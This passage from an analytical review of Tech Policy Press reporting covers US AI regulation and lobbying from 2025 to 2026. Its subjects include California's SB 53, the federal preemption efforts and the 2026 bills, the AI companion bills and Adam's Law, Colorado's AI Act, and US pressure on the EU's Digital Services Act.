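As first written, SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but much of the industry and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of researchers, who called for "targeted interventions" in their final report in June 2025. Wiener revised SB 53 to fit the report more closely.

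SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. It applies to developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties on those that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they check for catastrophic risks and respond to safety incidents;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, or before;
- send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

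The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and gives the public a way to report incidents. It does not require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which was the main provision of SB 1047.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not fit well with his decision to sign SB 53. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most advanced models, but SB 53 has the same limit. SB 53's lighter duties and the softer opposition to it probably explain more than the veto message does, though Lima-Strong did not point this out.

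The industry split over California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI responded politely after Newsom signed it. Trade groups whose members include some of these companies had urged a veto. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the state was regulating how companies develop AI, which he thought would hurt startups most. He also said that talks with Congress about a federal standard were encouraging. Advocacy groups welcomed the law, and one called it a victory for holding large technology companies accountable.

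Lima-Strong rightly wrote that other states might copy SB 53 if Congress did not preempt it first. By June 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) was listing New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside SB 53 as the leading state laws on frontier safety.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republicans in Congress tried again that fall to pass a moratorium. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, reported on November 18 that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was considering attaching it to the annual defense bill. The text was not public, and Lima-Strong wrote that nobody knew what form the moratorium would take.

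The arguments had changed little. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters held that companies could not innovate under many differing state rules, while opponents valued state experiments while the technology was moving so fast. That month, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that supports preemption, estimated that the policy would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, so it is better read as what the industry hopes will happen.

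Lima-Strong's main judgment was that congressional leaders would likely need a version of the moratorium "narrow enough" to overcome the opposition. He pointed to the 60 votes needed in the Senate and to Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, who had called the provision a "poison pill" and promised to block it. Congress then left the moratorium out of the defense bill. This outcome is consistent with his judgment but is weak evidence for it, because he had described what a successful version would need and no version succeeded.

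On December 11, President Trump acted without Congress, invoking his authority as president to set a national AI policy in Executive Order 14365, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, the same kind of pressure Senate Republicans had tried in the budget bill.

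Justin Hendrix, not Lima-Strong, wrote the Tech Policy Press stories on the signing of this order and on the 99–1 Senate vote. Lima-Strong's November article is the latest story on preemption that is easy to find under his byline, so readers need other sources for what followed.

The order does not override any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in a Tech Policy Press opinion piece that a president has no authority to override one. Virginia lawmakers still held back on AI bills in 2026, partly because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). They did so even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to say which laws it considered onerous.

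The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, the state legislature replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The original act was one of the laws that Americans for Responsible Innovation had thought the moratorium would likely block. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

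### The preemption bills of 2026

The best evidence for Lima-Strong's judgment is that sponsors of the main bipartisan effort repeatedly narrowed their proposal. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, by Republican Obernolte and Democrat Trahan, would override state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it came with federal requirements for developers, including whistleblower protection, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained.

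Many critics still found the bill too broad. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, called it "an incredibly broad preemption regime", as Route Fifty reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws. His objection carries particular weight because he wanted Congress to fix the bill, not drop it. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, came close to Lima-Strong's view from the previous November that preemption would need votes from both parties.

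In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for people and companies that use AI, and states' rules for their own purchases. Most of the laws in Lima-Strong's June 2025 article would probably be safe under these terms, but two of the three restricted areas are the main subjects of SB 53.

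The November elections then gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal law did. Broadband Breakfast asked whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It might well, because state legislatures could pass successors to SB 53 that went as far beyond the federal minimum as they liked.

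By then the proposal had gone from stopping nearly all state AI regulation to setting a minimum for part of it. Lima-Strong was right about the direction, but Democrats' gains in the House may explain the last step better than the Senate's 60-vote rule does. Even a narrow bill may not become law. Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. As of late November, Trahan had not released the revised text, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state's law was more protective than the federal one.

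## Reports on AI lobbying from records, letters and interviews

While Congress argued about whether to stop state AI laws, lobbyists in the states were trying to influence those laws. Lima-Strong's most detailed story about this lobbying is his September 2025 report from Sacramento. California's legislature had just passed two bills on AI companions, and Governor Newsom had until mid-October to decide on them.

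### The two companion bills

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering AI companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, mostly concerned disclosure. Companies would have to tell users they were talking to an AI if there was reason to think the users could be misled, and maintain a protocol for preventing content that encouraged suicide. Minors would also get a reminder every three hours, Newsday reported.

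The bills differed most in the standard companies had to meet. A company that took reasonable precautions could comply with SB 243 even if its chatbot sometimes failed. AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot away from children altogether if its failure was foreseeable. This was a demanding standard because chatbots are hard to make fully predictable.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, backed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the main technology trade groups opposed it. Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of the Chamber of Progress, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the bill's definition of a companion. Aodhan Downey, state policy manager at the trade group CCIA, told Lima-Strong that some standards, such as a restriction on companions that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy,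 were too subjective and would invite lawsuits.

Several technology groups opposed both bills at first, then accepted SB 243 after Padilla agreed to amendments. Because of those amendments, Common Sense, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support shortly before the final vote. Tech Oversight objected that the new text dropped audits by outside firms, delayed some requirements, and exempted video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians thought a weak law could be worse than none, because parents might believe their children were protected and other states might copy the law.

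Padilla answered that a bill protects no one if the legislature or the governor rejects it. He and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills, and both wanted Newsom to sign both. The idea that he had to choose between the bills came mainly from the outside groups.

### Records, letters and sources

Lima-Strong found in Meta's ad library that the American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads aimed at California politics. The network is a coalition of startups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Just over two dozen of the ads named AB 1064, while dozens of others attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. If the ads all cost about the same, the network spent perhaps $14,000 on those against AB 1064. The true figure could be quite different, and Meta's library doesn't cover ads on other companies'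 platforms.

The private letters are better evidence of what each group wanted. Without them, readers would know that Common Sense and Tech Oversight had changed sides, but not exactly when or why. The letters also show that the industry was divided. Downey was calling SB 243 reasonable while the American Innovators Network was asking Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that SB 243 would expose small companies to speculative lawsuits. Because the network wrote its letter to persuade Newsom, the letter is good evidence of its position but not of whether the lawsuits would happen. Lima-Strong did not say who gave him the letters, but whoever did probably had an interest in the outcome.

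The two unnamed people said SB 243's late amendments followed consultation with Newsom's office, which is the hardest claim in the story to check. The governor's staff might have demanded the weaker text, or only said which version Newsom was likely to sign. The office declined to comment.

The story disclosed its Tarbell Center grant and Omidyar's funding of both Tech Policy Press and Tech Oversight. *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), a podcast about the investigation, repeated the Tarbell disclosure. Lima-Strong's October follow-up mentions Tech Oversight again but includes neither disclosure. Such funding is more likely to affect which disputes a publication investigates than the numbers it reports, which anyone can check in the filings.

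### Adding up the money

The table gives the spending that Lima-Strong reported, with each group's position when the bills reached Newsom.

| Group | AB 1064 | SB 243 | Lobbying, January to June 2025 | Digital ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Against | Against | Nearly $200,000 | Roughly $10,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | Against | For | Nearly $200,000 | None reported |
| CCIA | Against | For | $60,000 | None reported |
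| American Innovators Network | Against | Against | $40,000 | Over $50,000 |
| Common Sense Media | For | Withdrew support | Over $94,000 | None reported |
| Tech Oversight California | For | Withdrew support | $1,500 | None reported |

The four industry groups reported just under $500,000 in lobbying, roughly five times the approximately $95,500 that the two advocacy groups reported. The ads bring the industry total to about $560,000. Both sides' totals are incomplete because the list leaves out the California Chamber of Commerce, individual companies such as Meta and Google, and the pediatricians.

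Each lobbying total covers many bills, so a group that spent nearly everything on AB 1064 and a group that mentioned the bill in a single meeting could file reports that look the same. The advocacy groups also still supported SB 243 in the first half of the year, so part of Common Sense's $94,000 may have gone toward helping a bill it later abandoned.

Lima-Strong warned that filings for the third quarter, when lobbying had probably peaked, were not yet public. They later showed that he was probably right about the peak. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reported that Meta's and Google's spending in Sacramento jumped in the second half of 2025 and that both companies listed AB 1064 among their bills. For the whole year, Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying the state and Google spent more than $3.5 million, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants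 are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Each figure is several times what the four trade groups together reported for the first half.

Some of the jump may have had little to do with AI. Capitol Weekly (2025) found that interest groups of all kinds paid California lobbying firms more in the third quarter than in either of the first two, as expected, since the legislature finishes its session in September. Google had also spent far more in 2024, about $10 million, when it was fighting AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. The trade groups' own third-quarter totals are hard to find in published reports, so the table is difficult to extend past June.

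Supporters of AB 1064 have claimed more than these records can establish. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the veto. That could be true, but only if the companies devoted a large share of their annual lobbying to this one bill or spent heavily in ways the filings don't cover. Bauer-Kahan said in February 2026 that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, "so it didn't make it to the governor's desk." But AB 1064 did reach his desk, and he vetoed it. The Daily Journal reporter thought Bauer-Kahan had a point about the spending but found her number hard to verify.

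Lobbying filings can also miss a good deal of influence. The Markup's *Google wasn’t against this privacy bill officially* (2025) described how Google kept its position on a different California bill private while paying groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce. CalMatters reported that Meta put $20 million into a political committee in July 2025 to support state candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. A legislator might think about that money while voting on AB 1064 even if no lobbyist mentioned it.

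### The veto and its explanation

On October 13, 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243. Lima-Strong wrote the next day that the governor was "largely siding with tech groups", though the headline omitted the word "largely".

As a description of the result, this is fair. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress got both of the decisions they wanted. It fits TechNet and the American Innovators Network less well, because they opposed SB 243 too, although the American Innovators Network (2025) still commended Newsom for the veto. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* called the decisions a "split verdict", which is also defensible. Newsom signed other child safety measures that day, as he announced in California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). One was Bauer-Kahan's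 bill to put warning labels on social media. (Lima-Strong gave its number as AB 65, apparently a slip for AB 56.)

Newsom's worry about a total ban for minors resembled the trade groups' criticisms, but that doesn't show that their lobbying caused the veto. He could have reached the same objection by reading the bill. If its definition of a companion covers most chatbots, and few chatbots can meet its safety standard, a ban is an obvious worry. Lobbyists also choose arguments they expect a governor to accept, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a year earlier gave them some idea of what would appeal to him.

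Newsom's stated reason is weak evidence that lobbying didn't matter. A governor who gave in to pressure would be unlikely to say so in a veto message, and would probably use the most respectable argument available. Better evidence would be a draft of the message, a record of meetings, or an aide's account of how Newsom made his decision. Lima-Strong had none of these for AB 1064. He noted the resemblance and attributed to Bauer-Kahan the accusation that Newsom had sided with "Big Tech".

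Later reporting found another possible channel of influence. California officials can ask companies to donate to nonprofits, and Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and a bipartisan group of legislators, according to CalMatters. Newsom's spokesperson said the donations do not influence the governor or any state decision. The payments show that Meta had a relationship with the people deciding on its products, but nothing connects the payments specifically to AB 1064.

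### Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to develop a children's AI safety bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). It was unclear at the time what would satisfy him. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan then joined Assemblymember Buffy Wicks to write SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. They named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose 2025 death they attribute to coaching by ChatGPT.

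*A Victory for Children*, from the California State Senate, lists the law's requirements. Companies must assess a companion's risks before releasing it, give parents control over settings such as time limits, and notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The law brings back independent audits, whose removal had helped turn the advocates against SB 243, and lets families sue over some violations. Companies must also either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

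However, AB 1064's central test is gone. Companies do not have to show that their chatbots could not foreseeably produce harmful outputs such as romantic role-play or encouragement of self-harm. Instead, they are liable if they fail to take "reasonable measures" against such outputs. This is much closer to SB 243's approach, but it covers more kinds of harm and has stronger enforcement.

The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, in a package that also restricted social media features for teenagers. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) counted 13 child safety bills in the package.

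Newsom said of his 2025 veto that he supported the bill's goal but not its method. That explanation is more believable because a year later he signed a strict law that used a different method. Lobbying could still have mattered. Companies gained a year under weaker rules, and Wicks said the bill's authors had negotiated with interested groups for months, so the industry may have helped shape the final text. But the industry did not get everything it wanted. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *American Innovators Network (AIN)* records that the network opposed SB 1119 and sent a lobbyist to testify at a committee hearing in June.

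### Colorado

A month before the Sacramento story, Lima-Strong hosted the Tech Policy Press podcast *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025), interviewing Jesse Paul and Taylor Dolven of the Colorado Sun, who supplied the knowledge of Colorado politics. State legislators had just held a special session on whether to expand or weaken the Colorado AI Act. After intense lobbying by industry and consumer groups, they delayed the law from February to June 2026 but otherwise left its text unchanged.

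People disagreed about who had won. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counted more than 150 lobbyists and argued that the session was "no victory for Big Tech", because the act was still law. But the delay gave opponents another legislative session, and they used it to get the act replaced.

The sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law blamed "massive amounts of money" from technology companies for its defeat, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The story's more informative evidence is that the replacement bill was virtually identical, with one exception, to a draft from a policy group that Governor Jared Polis had convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Comparing a draft with a bill can show where the wording came from, which spending totals can't. But it doesn't show who in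 the group asked for what, and some of the group's meetings were closed to the public.

### Pressure on Europe

The US government was meanwhile lobbying other governments. Lima-Strong and Jahangir (2025), in *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations*, cataloged the campaign against the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on harmful content online. The authors described pressure of several kinds:

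- President Trump threatened more tariffs on countries with digital taxes and platform rules, and his trade office listed the rules as a trade barrier;
- the State Department told diplomats to raise objections with European governments, and announced visa restrictions on foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans;
- the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign rules could break US law;
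- the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed companies and published a 145-page report accusing the EU of global censorship.

Much of this is easy to check, because the officials acted in public and wanted Europeans to notice. The rest came from other news organizations. Reuters, for example, had reported the State Department's cable and cited two sources for a plan to consider sanctions on European officials. The main original reporting seems to be a statement from a State Department spokesperson. The European Commission rejected the accusation of censorship, and Democrats on the House committee published a memo disputing the committee's report.

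Lima-Strong and Jahangir wrote that Republicans had "banded together" with technology industry leaders. They showed that the two groups wanted similar things and praised each other's efforts. Elon Musk's company X promoted the House report, and NetChoice, a lobbying group funded by Google, Meta, X and others, urged the administration to stand firm in trade talks. But the reporters did not describe any joint planning, and the two groups' interests were not identical. Ferguson's threat left companies at risk of European fines if they ignored Europe's law and FTC action if they obeyed it.

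The article describes one moment in a fast-moving negotiation. Tech Policy Press updated it a week after publication to add, among other things, Trump's latest tariff threat. The next day, the radio program *Marketplace* broadcast *U.S. officials pressure EU regulators to soften tech regulations* (2025), an interview with Lima-Strong about the article.

### AI lobbying in Congress

Stories by Lima-Strong about spending on AI lobbying in Congress are hard to find. His November 2025 article on the moratorium came closest. It described who supported and opposed the measure, including Republican governors who spoke out against it, but gave no lobbying figures. The Post's account of Sam Altman's 2023 dinner with lawmakers was more about access than money.

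Some of the same groups were active in both Washington and Sacramento. The American Innovators Network lobbied for the 2025 moratorium by contacting Senate offices and using targeted emails, calls and texts, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). If the moratorium had become law, it might have blocked bills like AB 1064 without further lobbying in Sacramento.

Lobbying spending is much higher in Washington than in California. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put federal AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone. In California, they had spent a little over $200,000 and $155,000 in all of 2025.

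Like the filings in Sacramento, federal filings do not divide spending by issue, so any total for "AI lobbying" depends on how it is counted. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) avoids that problem by counting all lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations. But Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gave two different periods for its total of $41.8 million, April to June and January to June. Only the six-month period fits the daily average in the title.
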